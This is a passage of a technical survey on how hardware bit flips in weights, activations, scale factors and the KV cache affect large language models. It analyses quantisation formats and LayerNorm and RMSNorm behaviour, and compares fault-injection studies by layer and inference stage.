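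For the same reason, going from 8-bit to 4-bit integer weights adds little or no protection; the large gain comes from replacing floating-point weights with integers. Bacellar and colleagues show that, for a small bit error rate $p$, the expected squared error of a $B$-bit integer weight is about $p(4^B-1)/3$, which falls steeply as $B$ falls, and they conclude that lower precision is more resilient. But this formula measures the error in integer steps, and a 4-bit weight has steps about 18 times as large as an 8-bit weight with the same range. When the step size is included, the 4-bit weight has an expected squared error about 28% higher at the same bit error rate. Real 4-bit schemes often give smaller groups of weights their own scales, which recovers some of the difference.

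### Where the protection fails

Sun and colleagues' GPTQ test flipped bits only in the weights, but a quantised model also contains other numbers, some of them in floating point.

Scale factors are the most obvious weak point in a quantised model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes INT8 models in which each output channel has one 32-bit floating-point scale. A flipped exponent bit in that scale rescales every weight in the channel. But a channel with 4,096 INT8 weights has 32,768 weight bits and only 32 scale bits, so only about one random flip in 1,000 lands in a scale. A common 4-bit layout uses a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, which raises the share to about one in 33. Only one of those 16 bits is the top exponent bit, so a random flip hits a top exponent bit one time in 528, compared with one in 16 for an unquantised 16-bit model.

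More elaborate compression can spread the damage much further. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) examines schemes that regenerate weights from stored random seeds. One selected flip changed a single weight in an unquantised model and 70 weights under AWQ, a 4-bit method. Under a seed-based scheme called Seed-Q, it changed 16.77 million weights, as many as a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains. The resulting error was 1.41 times the magnitude of the original matrix. Replacing the matrix with an unrelated one of equal magnitude would give the same figure, $\sqrt2$, so almost nothing of the original weights was left.

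Integer accumulators, which hold the running sums of a matrix multiplication, are another exception. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) quantised the inputs to INT8 and flipped bits in the 32-bit integer results. Adding 4,096 products of INT8 numbers between −127 and 127 gives at most about 66 million, but flipping bit 30 changes the sum by more than a billion. How much of this error is passed on depends on the output format. The model converts the key projection's result back to INT8, so the error stops growing once the number reaches the INT8 limit. The attention output projection passes its result on in floating point, which has a much higher limit. Flips in the low bits had a negligible effect in both places.

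Finally, a bounded change in a weight can still change the output a lot, because the layer multiplies the weight by an activation. A weight error of 0.5 shifts the output by 0.5 if the activation is 1, but by 500 if it is 1,000. Even in INT8, a flip can therefore cause a large output error if the weight multiplies an outlier channel, a coordinate with unusually large activations. A large weight also increases the scale for its whole group, so a flip in any other weight in the group can cause a larger error.

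A single deliberately chosen bit flip can ruin a model even when its weights are stored in INT8. *SBFA* (2025) searched for bits with this effect. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it found 15 such bits in the bfloat16 version and three in the INT8 version. When the search could change only INT8 weights, one flip was often enough, although some cases required up to seven. These results show that a small numerical change can be harmful, but they don't establish that outlier channels were responsible.

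### Eight-bit and four-bit floating point

Newer hardware also supports floating-point formats with eight or four bits. *NestedFP* (2025) notes that E4M3, an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, is generally more accurate for language-model inference than E5M2, which has five and two. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 also produces a smaller error in E4M3, where the result is 128, than in E5M2, where it is 32,768, as in float16. Because E4M3 has no infinity and very few NaN patterns, the same flip turns 1 into 256 rather than infinity. FP8 models also use scale factors, which have the same weakness as those in integer models.

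The main fault study of FP8 in language models concerns training. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated permanent defects in an NVIDIA H100 chip and replayed the resulting error patterns while training small GPT-2 models from scratch. They rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by bfloat16 and float16, because the final perplexities varied least in FP8. But a crashed run has no final perplexity, and the crash rates for the smaller model run the other way:

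| Format | Crashed | Finished with perplexity changed by more than 1% | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 33.2% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 42.4% |

Float16 is the most resilient format by total damage, and FP8 is the least. FP8 is the most resilient only when silent damage alone is counted. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the extra crashes in bfloat16 and FP8 to a narrower range than float16's, but this can't be right for bfloat16, whose range is far wider. Float16 and bfloat16 rank in the same order by total damage as in the inference studies, although recurring defects in training are a very different test from a single flip in a finished model.

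No fault-injection study of language models in the 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 appears to have been published yet, but the error from one flipped bit is easy to calculate. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), both formats can store only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 before scaling. Flipping the top exponent bit exchanges 0 with 2, 0.5 with 3, 1 with 4, and 1.5 with 6. Flipping the sign bit can cause the largest change, from 6 to −6. The 4-bit values cannot represent infinity or NaN.

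Bit flips in the scales are more dangerous. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale made entirely of exponent bits. If the scale is $2^{-5}$, flipping its top bit makes it $2^{123}$, and every nonzero value in the block becomes as extreme as a badly corrupted bfloat16 number. The block has 136 bits, so a random flip has a one in 136 chance of hitting that bit. NVFP4 uses smaller blocks of 16 values with an E4M3 scale (*Golden Ruler*, 2026). A random flip in one of these blocks has a higher chance, one in 72, of hitting the scale's top exponent bit, but it changes the 16 values by a factor of only about 256.

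## How do LayerNorm and RMSNorm respond to one very large activation?

In both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, one very large activation largely determines the number that divides the whole vector. After normalisation, that activation is close to a fixed maximum and the others are close to zero, so the next layer computes almost the same result regardless of the token.

Suppose half the entries of a vector of width $d$ are 1 and half are −1, and a fault changes one of the 1s to a large positive number $A$, the spike. For now, we ignore the learned gain, the bias and the tiny constant $\epsilon$.

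### RMSNorm: one divisor for every entry

The squares of the faulty vector add up to $A^2+d-1$, so its root mean square is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{A^2+d-1}{d}}$$

RMSNorm divides every entry by $r$:

$$\text{spike}\;\to\;\frac{\sqrt d\,A}{\sqrt{A^2+d-1}},\qquad \text{ordinary entries}\;\to\;\frac{\pm\sqrt d}{\sqrt{A^2+d-1}}$$

As $A$ grows, the spike approaches $\sqrt d$ and the other entries shrink towards zero, roughly as $\sqrt d/A$. For any input, no normalized entry can exceed $\sqrt d$ in magnitude, because no single square can exceed the sum of all the squares. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound and calls the resulting vector sparse, since only the spike is far from zero.

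At a width of 4,096, the ceiling and the turning point are both 64. At $A=64$, the spike's square equals the sum of the squares of all the other entries, and the ordinary entries keep 71% of their size. They keep 6% at $A=1{,}000$ and 0.2% at $A=32{,}768$, which is the result of flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 in float16.

For ordinary entries of other sizes, what matters is the length $L$ of the rest of the vector. The ordinary entries make up a fraction $L/\sqrt{A^2+L^2}$ of the normalised vector's length, so the turning point is at $A=L$. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured a median magnitude of about 0.2. If the entries were normally distributed, their root mean square would be about 0.3 and the turning point about 19. A flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311 would then leave the other entries with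 about 1.4% of their size. (On a token that already carries a massive activation in the thousands, $L$ is far larger, and a fault of 1,311 changes much less.)

A wider model tolerates a somewhat larger spike because the turning point grows with $\sqrt d$. Several spikes do more damage than one. The faulty matrix unit at ByteDance produced runs of four neighbouring wrong numbers. Four entries of 1,000 would each be normalized to 32, and the ordinary entries would shrink to 3% of their size.

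A fault that sets one ordinary entry to zero changes the divisor by about 0.01%. But if the fault zeroes a massive activation of 1,000 that the model itself produced, the divisor drops from 15.7 to 1, and all the other entries become almost 16 times larger than they should be.

### LayerNorm: the same ceiling, plus an offset

As Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, put it, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to the centred vector, which is the original minus its mean. The other entries in the example add up to −1, so the mean is $(A-1)/d$, which is about $A/d$ for a large spike. Subtracting it leaves the spike at about $A(d-1)/d$ and pushes every other entry to about $-A/d$. The standard deviation is about $A\sqrt{d-1}/d$, and dividing by it gives

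$$\text{spike}\;\to\;\sqrt{d-1},\qquad \text{every other entry}\;\to\;-\frac{1}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

At width 4,096 these limits are 63.99 for the spike and −0.0156 for every other entry. The spike is practically as large as under RMSNorm, but the other entries share a small offset of the opposite sign. Across all $d-1$ of these entries, the offset has a length of exactly 1, in a vector of length 64.

| Spike $A$ | Spike after RMSNorm | Ordinary entries after RMSNorm | Entries of 1 after LayerNorm | Entries of −1 after LayerNorm |
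|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | ±0.988 | 0.986 | −0.990 |
| 64 | 45.3 | ±0.707 | 0.696 | −0.718 |
| 1,000 | 63.9 | ±0.064 | 0.048 | −0.079 |
| 32,768 | 64.0 | ±0.002 | −0.014 | −0.018 |

In the last row, entries that started at 1 have become negative. This happens once the mean exceeds 1, which requires a spike of about 4,100. Above that size, the offset from subtracting the mean is larger than what remains of the token's own content.

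The offset looks alarming beside such small numbers, yet it usually changes the next layer's output very little. Suppose the next layer multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$, and the spike is in entry $i$. In the limit, the product is about

$$64\,(W_i-\overline W)$$

where $W_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix and $\overline W$ is the average of all its columns. RMSNorm gives $64\,W_i$, so the offset does nothing except subtract the average column. If positive and negative weights are mixed at random, they nearly cancel in that average, and its entries are about 1/64 the size of a typical weight. The offset matters only if the weights in some rows lean strongly to one sign, so that the matrix responds strongly to a uniform input.

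### What the next layer receives

After a large spike, the next layer's output is close to one column of its weight matrix, multiplied by 64 or −64. The spike's position determines the column and its sign determines the sign of the multiplier, so the output depends very little on the token's meaning.

If a fault puts a spike of 1,000 in the same entry of two tokens with unrelated content, their normalised vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.996. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such vectors "near-constant" and found that the spikes LLaMA2-7B produces without a fault have the same effect on the tokens that carry them. An attention layer therefore computes almost the same query, key and value for a token with a large spike, regardless of what the token was.

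A spike may corrupt the output without noticeably changing its size. With random weights of typical size $s$, a healthy input of 4,096 entries of size 1 gives outputs of about $64s$, because the positive and negative terms partly cancel. A spike of 64 multiplied by one weight also gives about $64s$. But if column $i$ contains unusually large weights, the output will be unusually large.

In exact arithmetic, the normalisation shrinks the token's content without destroying it, because the ordinary entries keep their proportions to one another. Ni and colleagues use this in a proof. They append a large constant $M$ to a vector, apply RMSNorm, and then multiply by a matrix that drops the constant and scales the other entries back up. This recovers the original vector with an error that falls as $1/M^2$. The method works because the matrix was built for a spike of known size. After a hardware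 fault, the weights are still set for entries of ordinary size, so they don't undo the shrinkage.

Rounding can then remove some of the ordinary entries' remaining contribution. At $A=32{,}768$, these entries together contribute about 0.2% of the next layer's output. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, so much of that contribution disappears. Float16 rounds to within 0.05% and keeps more of it.

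The learned gain rescales the spike but can't undo the shrinking of the other entries. It multiplies entry $i$ by $g_i$, so the spike's maximum size becomes $64\,|g_i|$. Since a matrix multiplication follows, this is equivalent to multiplying column $i$ of the matrix by $g_i$. A fault in a channel with a small gain therefore does less direct harm. With $A=1{,}000$, a gain of 0.001 would cut the spike to 0.064, the same size as the ordinary entries if their gain is 1. But the division has already reduced those entries to 6% of their original size, so the next layer would receive a vector of length 4 instead of 64.

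The spike doesn't shrink LayerNorm's learned bias, because the model adds the bias after the division. As the spike grows, the ordinary entries approach $b_j-g_j/\sqrt{d-1}$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) expresses the general bound geometrically. LayerNorm's output always lies on an ellipsoid centred on the bias, and the gains set its dimensions. A spike moves the output to a nearly fixed point on that ellipsoid, one that may never have occurred in training.

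The other entries are lost because they share a divisor with the spike. DynamicTanh, a replacement for normalisation, passes each entry separately through a function that levels off at 1 and −1, so it would cap a spike without changing the rest of the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models and got a perplexity of 10.0 with DynamicTanh and 10.1 with ordinary pre-norm RMSNorm, so a model can apparently learn language without the shared divisor. However, they did not inject faults.

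### Small errors and the Jacobian

Most bit flips cause small errors. If a small error $\delta$ enters RMSNorm, the output changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry.

The derivation takes two steps. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the output directly by $\delta/r$. It also changes the divisor $r$ by $x^\top\delta/(dr)$, which rescales the whole vector. Together,

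$$J=\frac1r\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right),\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d}+\epsilon}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the error points along $x$ itself, it only makes the vector longer or shorter, and the division by $r$ undoes that. The two terms in the bracket cancel (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$), so the error vanishes. If the error is at right angles to $x$, the second term is zero and RMSNorm just divides the error by $r$. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, describe these effects as a projection that removes the part of an error along the vector, followed by a rescaling.

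In the spike example with $A=1{,}000$, the divisor is 15.7, so an error of 0.1 in an ordinary entry becomes about 0.006 after normalisation. The entry also shrinks, from 1 to 0.064, so the error is still 10% of it. An error in the spike itself is almost parallel to the activation vector, so it barely changes the spike's normalised value. If the spike grows from 1,000 to 1,100, that value rises only from 63.87 to 63.89, but the ordinary entries shrink by another 9%, from 0.064 to 0.058.

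Dividing by $r$ reduces an error only if $r$ is above 1. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, point out that a common way of initialising a model gives its embeddings a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$. At width 4,096 that is about 0.01, so the first normalisation multiplies errors by about 100. It multiplies the ordinary entries equally, so again the error doesn't grow relative to them. The constant $\epsilon$ limits this magnification. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), LayerNorm can magnify a small error by at most the largest gain divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is about 316 for an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ and a gain of 1.

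During training, error signals called gradients pass from later layers to earlier ones through the transpose of the same Jacobian. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that RMSNorm multiplies these gradients by at most the largest gain divided by $r$. Their measurements in models of 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters agree with the formula, since tokens with larger activations had more strongly reduced gradients.

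LayerNorm's Jacobian has one more term:

$$J=\frac1\sigma\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}-\frac{zz^\top}{d}\right),\qquad z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and the formula leaves out $\epsilon$. *Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that RMSNorm removes errors in one direction and LayerNorm removes them in two, the second of which is a uniform shift of all entries. Adding 10 to every entry of the example vector leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, while RMSNorm turns the entries 11 and 9 into about 1.09 and 0.90, which almost hides the original pattern. When a fault affects a single entry, only 1/4,096 of its squared size lies in the uniform-shift direction, so removing that part offers practically no protection against a spike.

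The Jacobian is reliable only for small errors. Starting from the clean vector of 1s and −1s, it predicts that a spike of 1,000 would stay at about 1,000 after RMSNorm and that the other entries would shrink by 24%. The actual spike after RMSNorm is 64, and the other entries shrink by 94%. A linear approximation misses the upper limit on the output because the divisor barely changes under a small error but grows almost in proportion to a large one.

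A larger $\epsilon$ does not help against a spike either. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) proposes raising $\epsilon$ in selected LayerNorm layers to reduce the effect of rounding errors. This helps when the variance of the vector is comparable to $\epsilon$. With a spike of 1,000, the variance is about 245, so even an $\epsilon$ of 1 would change the divisor by only 0.2%.

### When the squares overflow

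So far the arithmetic has had unlimited range. In a real program, a spike above about $1.8\times10^{19}$ overflows float32 when the normalisation squares it.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes a PyTorch version of RMSNorm for Google's Gemma models. It converts the vector to float32, squares the entries, averages the squares, adds $\epsilon$, takes one over the square root, and multiplies every entry by the result. If a bit flip in bfloat16 has turned 0.5 into $1.7\times10^{38}$, the square of that entry overflows to infinity, so the average is infinite and one over its square root is zero. The spike itself is still finite, so multiplying every entry by zero gives a vector of zeros.

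*Source code for olmo_core.nn.layer_norm*, from the OLMo-core library for training the open OLMo models, performs the same steps in the same order, as does an RMSNorm module in the PyTorch documentation. Both apply the gain after converting back to the original format, whereas the Gemma version applies it before. The order makes no difference here because any finite gain times zero is zero. Optimised GPU versions can order the operations differently, so the result could vary between systems.

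If the spike is infinite, its square is also infinite and the multiplier is again zero, but infinity times zero is NaN. RMSNorm therefore returns NaN in the spike's entry and zeros everywhere else. The next matrix multiplication includes the NaN in every sum, so its whole output becomes NaN.

LayerNorm responds to finite and infinite spikes much as RMSNorm does. vLLM passes a float32 copy of the vector to PyTorch's standard LayerNorm function. A LayerNorm kernel hosted on Hugging Face shows how such a calculation can work. It reads one entry at a time and updates a running mean and a running sum of squared deviations. With a finite spike of $1.7\times10^{38}$, the mean stays finite but the sum overflows. Dividing by the infinite standard deviation gives zeros, so the output is just the bias. With an infinite spike, the mean becomes infinite, and subtracting it from the spike gives NaN. The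 NaN enters the sum and, through it, every entry of the output, one step earlier than with RMSNorm.

How often the square overflows depends on the number format. When the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 number below 1 flips, the square of the result overflows unless the original was smaller than about $5\times10^{-20}$. Almost every such flip in a nonzero entry of the residual stream therefore makes the next RMSNorm output a zero vector. The nearly fixed vector with one entry at 64 is typical of float16, because the square of the largest finite float16 number is only about four billion. A check for infinity or NaN after the normalisation would miss both vectors.

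Conversion to float32 is essential for float16 models because squaring any entry above 256 in float16 would cause an overflow, and healthy models contain activations larger than that. When a model runs in float16, the Gemma code in vLLM also adds the layer's output to the residual stream in float32 and keeps the sum in that format, so the sum of two large finite numbers doesn't become infinite when it exceeds 65,504.

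### Pre-norm and post-norm

In a pre-norm model, the layers' outputs simply add up in the unscaled stream, so after $n$ layers

$$x_n=x_0+\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}F_k(\mathrm{Norm}(x_k))$$

A spike in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds a large number of the opposite sign to the same entry. While it remains, it is in the input to every later normalisation, so every later layer receives a distorted vector. Jaca and colleagues point out that normalisation removes the part of an error parallel to the stream vector from the layer's input, but the residual connection still carries that part forward.

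But the stream also keeps the token's ordinary entries at full size. Layers can't read them properly while the spike is there, but they remain stored underneath it. They also grow as layers add to them, which slowly reduces the spike's dominance. Suppose each layer adds independent entries of size 1. After a spike of 1,000, the ordinary entries initially have 6% of their normal size in the normalised vector. After 64 more layers, the number in a model of 32 blocks, they would have 46%. With a spike of 32,768 they would still have less than 2%. (Real layers don't add independent numbers, and many of the additions after the fault would be wrong, so this is only a rough picture.)

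If the spike persists to the end of a pre-norm model, it dominates the last normalisation before the logits. The logits are then close to one column of the final matrix multiplied by a fixed constant, so greedy decoding picks the same token almost every time, regardless of the text. If squaring the spike causes an overflow, RMSNorm outputs zeros and every token gets the same score.

In a post-norm model, the next normalisation shrinks a spike of 1,000 in the residual stream to 64, and the other entries to 6% of their size. Under the same assumption about later layers, each further addition and normalisation divides the spike by about $\sqrt2$, so after ten layers it is about 2. The token's earlier content shrinks at the same rate, so it remains at 6% of what it would have been without the fault. New content replaces it, but the layers compute much of that from the corrupted vector. Post-norm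 therefore removes the spike faster than pre-norm but preserves less of the token's earlier content.

Overflow widens the difference between post-norm and pre-norm models. In a post-norm model with RMSNorm, a finite spike above $1.8\times10^{19}$ in the residual stream overflows when squared, and the entire stream for that token becomes zero. In a pre-norm model, the spike and the ordinary entries both remain in the stream.

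Some recent models also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) lists OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 as having an RMSNorm between the feed-forward layer and the addition. Kan and colleagues call normalisation at both the input and the output "Peri-LN", and show that it limits the average size of the stream's entries to at most linear growth with depth. Their bound for pre-norm with weight decay, a training method that discourages large weights, allows exponential growth.

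Output normalisation greatly reduces the effect of a fault inside one layer on the next. Suppose the down-projection produces a spike of 32,768. Without output normalisation, the spike enters the residual stream at that size, and the next layer receives the other entries at 0.2% of their normal size. With output normalisation and a gain of 1, the spike enters at 64, and the next layer receives the other entries at about 71% of their normal size. The fault still spoils nearly all of the faulty layer's contribution.

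Overflow may be less harmful there than a moderate spike. If a bfloat16 flip produces $10^{38}$ in the down-projection's output, the code described above turns that output into zeros, which leave the stream unchanged when added, so the token only misses one layer's contribution. An infinite value would still become NaN and enter the stream. A spike that arises after the output normalisation, for example in the addition itself, enters the stream at full size.

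## How does an error spread through layers, tokens and generated text?

One wrong activation can corrupt its token's whole residual vector after a single matrix multiplication. The error can then reach later tokens through attention, and later words through the text the model has already generated. A wrong weight affects every token from the start.

### From one activation to later tokens

Suppose a fault adds an error $\delta$ to entry $k$ of the up-projection's output for one token. The feed-forward layer multiplies that entry by the matching gate value $\phi(g_k)$, where $g=W_{\text{gate}}\,x$. If the gate value is close to zero, the error almost disappears. Otherwise, the down-projection multiplies it by column $k$ of its matrix, and the residual stream changes by

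$$\Delta x=\delta\,\phi(g_k)\,W_{\text{down}}[:,k]$$

Every entry of the token's residual vector is now wrong. If a float16 flip has turned 0.5 into 32,768, the gate value is 0.1 and the weights in the column are around 0.02, then each entry is off by about 66. If the entries were around 1 before the error, the next RMSNorm shrinks the token's own content to about 1.5% of its size. The rest of the normalised vector is the pattern of column $k$, regardless of the token.

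The next attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the corrupted token's vector. Attention at later tokens uses the key and the value. If a later token gives the corrupted one an attention weight of 2%, the wrong value has a weight of 2% in the later token's average. The harm is often small, because normalisation has rescaled the vector and the wrong value therefore usually has an ordinary size. The wrong key can do more harm, because it can change the attention weight itself. Attention in these models is causal, which means that each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, so an error of any size cannot reach earlier tokens.

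Sun and colleagues flipped the top bit of one number in the up-projection output of block 10 and mapped the size of the activations that followed, with one row per token. The down-projection's output contained one row of extremely large values. These were gone after the next normalisation, and Sun and colleagues describe the fault as masked. But the map shows only size, so a vector pointing in the wrong direction could look normal on it.

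### A wrong weight reaches every token

Sun and colleagues then flipped the top bit of a single weight at the same place. If the weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ is off by $\Delta$, the output for token $t$ is off by $\Delta\,x_{t,j}$. The error appears in entry $k$ of every token, which is a whole column on the map. The down-projection then spreads it to every entry of every token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a model of width 4,096, the wrong weight has corrupted about four million numbers at this point, compared with 4,096 for the wrong activation. Tokens for which $x_{t,j}$ is near zero have little direct error, but attention may still pass them errors from the corrupted keys and values of other tokens.

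A corrupted weight stays wrong at every decode step. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, memory faults did more harm on average than computation faults, which they attribute to memory faults spreading more widely. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in text generation. When they injected faults during prefill, the three models' average performance loss on HumanEval was nearly twice as large with a wrong weight as with a wrong activation.

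### Tracing faults during training

Xia and colleagues followed errors from each part of a block while training two small models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one module's output. This is far harsher than a single bit flip, but it makes the differences between the paths errors take easy to see.

Errors in the queries and keys shrank as they passed through the network. Softmax keeps the attention layer's output an average of the value vectors, however large a wrong score is. The layer may average the wrong tokens, but it can't produce a vector larger than the largest value vector. Adding the result to the residual stream then dilutes the error further. Errors in the values, the attention output and the feed-forward layer have no such limit, and they appeared as abnormally large changes in the residual stream.

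The effect on training was the opposite. Faults in the values and the feed-forward layer caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but these faded over later, fault-free steps. The damage from query and key faults appeared mainly at the end of training, which Xia and colleagues attribute to wrong attention weights continuing to influence the parameter updates. The pattern held when they cut the share of faulty steps to 0.1%, moved the faults from layer 20 to layer 10, or corrupted 1% of each output instead of a fixed number of elements. A finished model receives no more updates, so this delayed damage does not occur when it answers a prompt. Within one forward pass, the error should still spread much as it does during training.

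### Are early or late blocks more sensitive?

Two studies disagree about how a fault's effect depends on its depth. Huang and colleagues injected computation faults into one block at a time during the first-token pass, keeping the module, position and bit the same. On the ARC science questions, Phi scored 85.2% without faults, 81.26% to 82.21% with faults in any one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.16% to 80.39% with faults in any one of the last three. DeepSeek and Gemma also did worst with faults in their last few blocks.

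Xie and colleagues found earlier layers more vulnerable to errors than later ones, though they describe the layers as broadly comparable and report no statistical test of the difference. They tested how well OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, predicted the last word of a passage, and measured LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

Sampling error could explain a low score in any one of Phi's last three blocks, but it is a less likely explanation for the pattern as a whole. ARC's harder test set has 1,172 questions. With ten independent injections per question and about 4% of runs losing a correct answer, the margin of error for one block would be about 0.35 points. But fixing the position and the bit makes repeated runs on the same question nearly alike. If the ten runs on each question count as only one observation, the margin is about 1.1 points, which is more than the 0.87 points between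 the worst early block and the best late one. If chance alone separated the blocks, however, the three lowest scores would fall on the last three of 32 blocks only once in 4,960 times.

The difference is also small compared with the accuracy lost to faults in any block. Faults in the first 29 blocks lower accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points, and faults in the last three lower it by 4.8 to 5.0. If faults strike all blocks equally often, the last three account for only about 13% of the lost accuracy.

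Huang and colleagues attribute the result to self-correction, since early errors pass through many more layers that can repair them than late errors do. Their data fit this explanation poorly. If each layer repaired some of the error, a fault in block 1 should do clearly less harm than one in block 25, yet accuracy is almost the same wherever the fault occurs in the first 29 blocks. Any repair seems to need only a few blocks.

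The stage of inference may explain much of the conflict. Huang and colleagues' fault struck while the model was processing only the last prompt token, with clean keys and values for all the others in the cache. Xie and colleagues injected errors during prefill, when an early fault can corrupt the keys and values in every later block and a late fault can corrupt them in only a few. In the extreme case, a fault in the last block's feed-forward layer can't reach any other token, because no attention layer follows it. During prefill the model uses only the last prompt token's logits to choose a word, so such a fault on any earlier prompt token can't change the answer. (It does count in a perplexity test, which scores every token's prediction.)

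The number of faults has an effect in the same direction. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit, while Xie and colleagues flipped bits at a given error rate in all the components of a block at once. The second method can corrupt many tokens together and leave later layers with little clean context.

The number format could also affect how an error's relative size changes with depth. Xie and colleagues' integer flips shift every result by the same number of steps. The residual stream of a pre-norm model tends to grow with depth, so an error of fixed size is relatively larger in an early block. A float16 flip multiplies the value, so its error grows with the activations. But the scale factors that convert integers back to ordinary numbers differ between layers, which could cancel the effect of depth on integer flips.

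The stage of inference has the most support of the three explanations because it follows from the model's structure. Injecting the same flip into every block, first during prefill and then during the first-token pass, would test it directly.

### Prefill, the first token and later steps

Huang and colleagues' averages over three models show how much the timing of a fault matters:

| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, wrong activation | BoolQ, wrong weight | HumanEval, wrong activation | HumanEval, wrong weight |
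|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71% | 83.71% | 42.43% | 42.43% |
| Prefill | 82.81% | 82.05% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| First token | 79.47% | 83.12% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| A random later step | 83.71% | 83.71% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

The largest drop on BoolQ comes from wrong activations at the first token, where Phi alone fell from 84.00% to 79.35%. In that pass the model processes one token, and its output is the answer. A wrong activation during prefill usually lands on one of several hundred other tokens, many of which have little to do with the answer. A wrong weight does more damage on BoolQ during prefill than during the first-token pass, because it affects the whole prompt instead of one token.

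These figures give the harm per fault, but a fault is far more likely during prefill. With a 500-token prompt, prefill involves roughly 500 times as much calculation as the first-token pass. If every calculation is equally likely to go wrong, prefill faults would cause about 100 times as many wrong answers on BoolQ as first-token faults, even though each one does less than a quarter of the damage, so protecting only the first token would leave most of the expected harm.

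With wrong weights, the average HumanEval score was 0.8 points lower when the fault began at the first token than when it began at prefill. The other three generative benchmarks showed differences of 0.3 to 0.7 points in the same direction. This is unexpected, because a fault that begins at prefill lasts longer and should do at least as much harm. Sampling error may explain these results, and if so, differences of half a point elsewhere in the data are weak evidence.

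Xie and colleagues also found that prefill was more sensitive to errors than decoding when they tested LLaMA-2-7B on news summaries and school mathematics. They attribute this to prefill supplying most of the keys and values used to compute each new token. But they injected errors at a given rate, and a long prompt involves more calculations than a short answer, so prefill may also have received more errors.

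Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi at decode steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and found that answers were less likely to recover from the earlier ones. An early fault affects more of the answer, because a wrong word influences everything written after it and a wrong weight stays in use for the remaining steps.

The position of a step only partly explains how sensitive it is to faults. On one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. Ten failures in 100 would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were the same as at the other steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sensitive steps produce tokens on which the reasoning depends, such as the numbers in a calculation, but they did not test this.

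### Errors in the stored context

A fault can also corrupt the KV cache directly. An error in a value entry affects a later token in proportion to that token's attention weight on the corrupted one. An error in a key entry changes the attention score instead. In a head of width 128, the score is the dot product of query and key divided by $\sqrt{128}$, so an error of 100 in a key entry, multiplied by a query entry of 1, raises the score by about 8.8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the corrupted token's weight grows about 7,000-fold relative to the other tokens. An equal error of the opposite sign shrinks the relative weight by the same factor, to almost nothing.

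In Huang and colleagues' tests on ARC, random bit flips in the key-value cache lowered accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, less than flips in the weights during prefill did. Keys and values were about equally sensitive. Phi's accuracy was 84.16% with flips in the keys and 84.28% with flips in the values.

Sensitivity varied more between layers. Phi scored 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. Huang and colleagues conclude that the role of a layer's attention matters more than its depth. This is plausible, but the two scores are hard to interpret. Both are below Phi's overall score with cache faults, about 84.4%, so the layer test probably used harsher faults or different questions. The smallest sample that gives both percentages is 120 runs, which would leave each score with a margin of error of seven or eight points.

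A cache fault becomes more serious when many users share the cache. Many applications put the same instructions before every user's question. With prefix caching, vLLM can store the keys and values of these instructions once and let every request read the same copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped one bit in such a copy while Qwen3-8B was answering questions. They studied this as a possible attack but chose the corrupted positions at random, so their results also apply to an accidental fault at the same bit.

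Their method separates changed answers from harmful changes. They recorded the model's correct answers without a fault, flipped a bit in the stored values at each of 30 positions, and ran the same requests again. Without a flip, the two runs matched exactly. The results below are for flips of the highest mantissa bit, with 95% intervals in the last column:

| Task | Correct answers whose text changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
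|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% (0 to 6.2%) |
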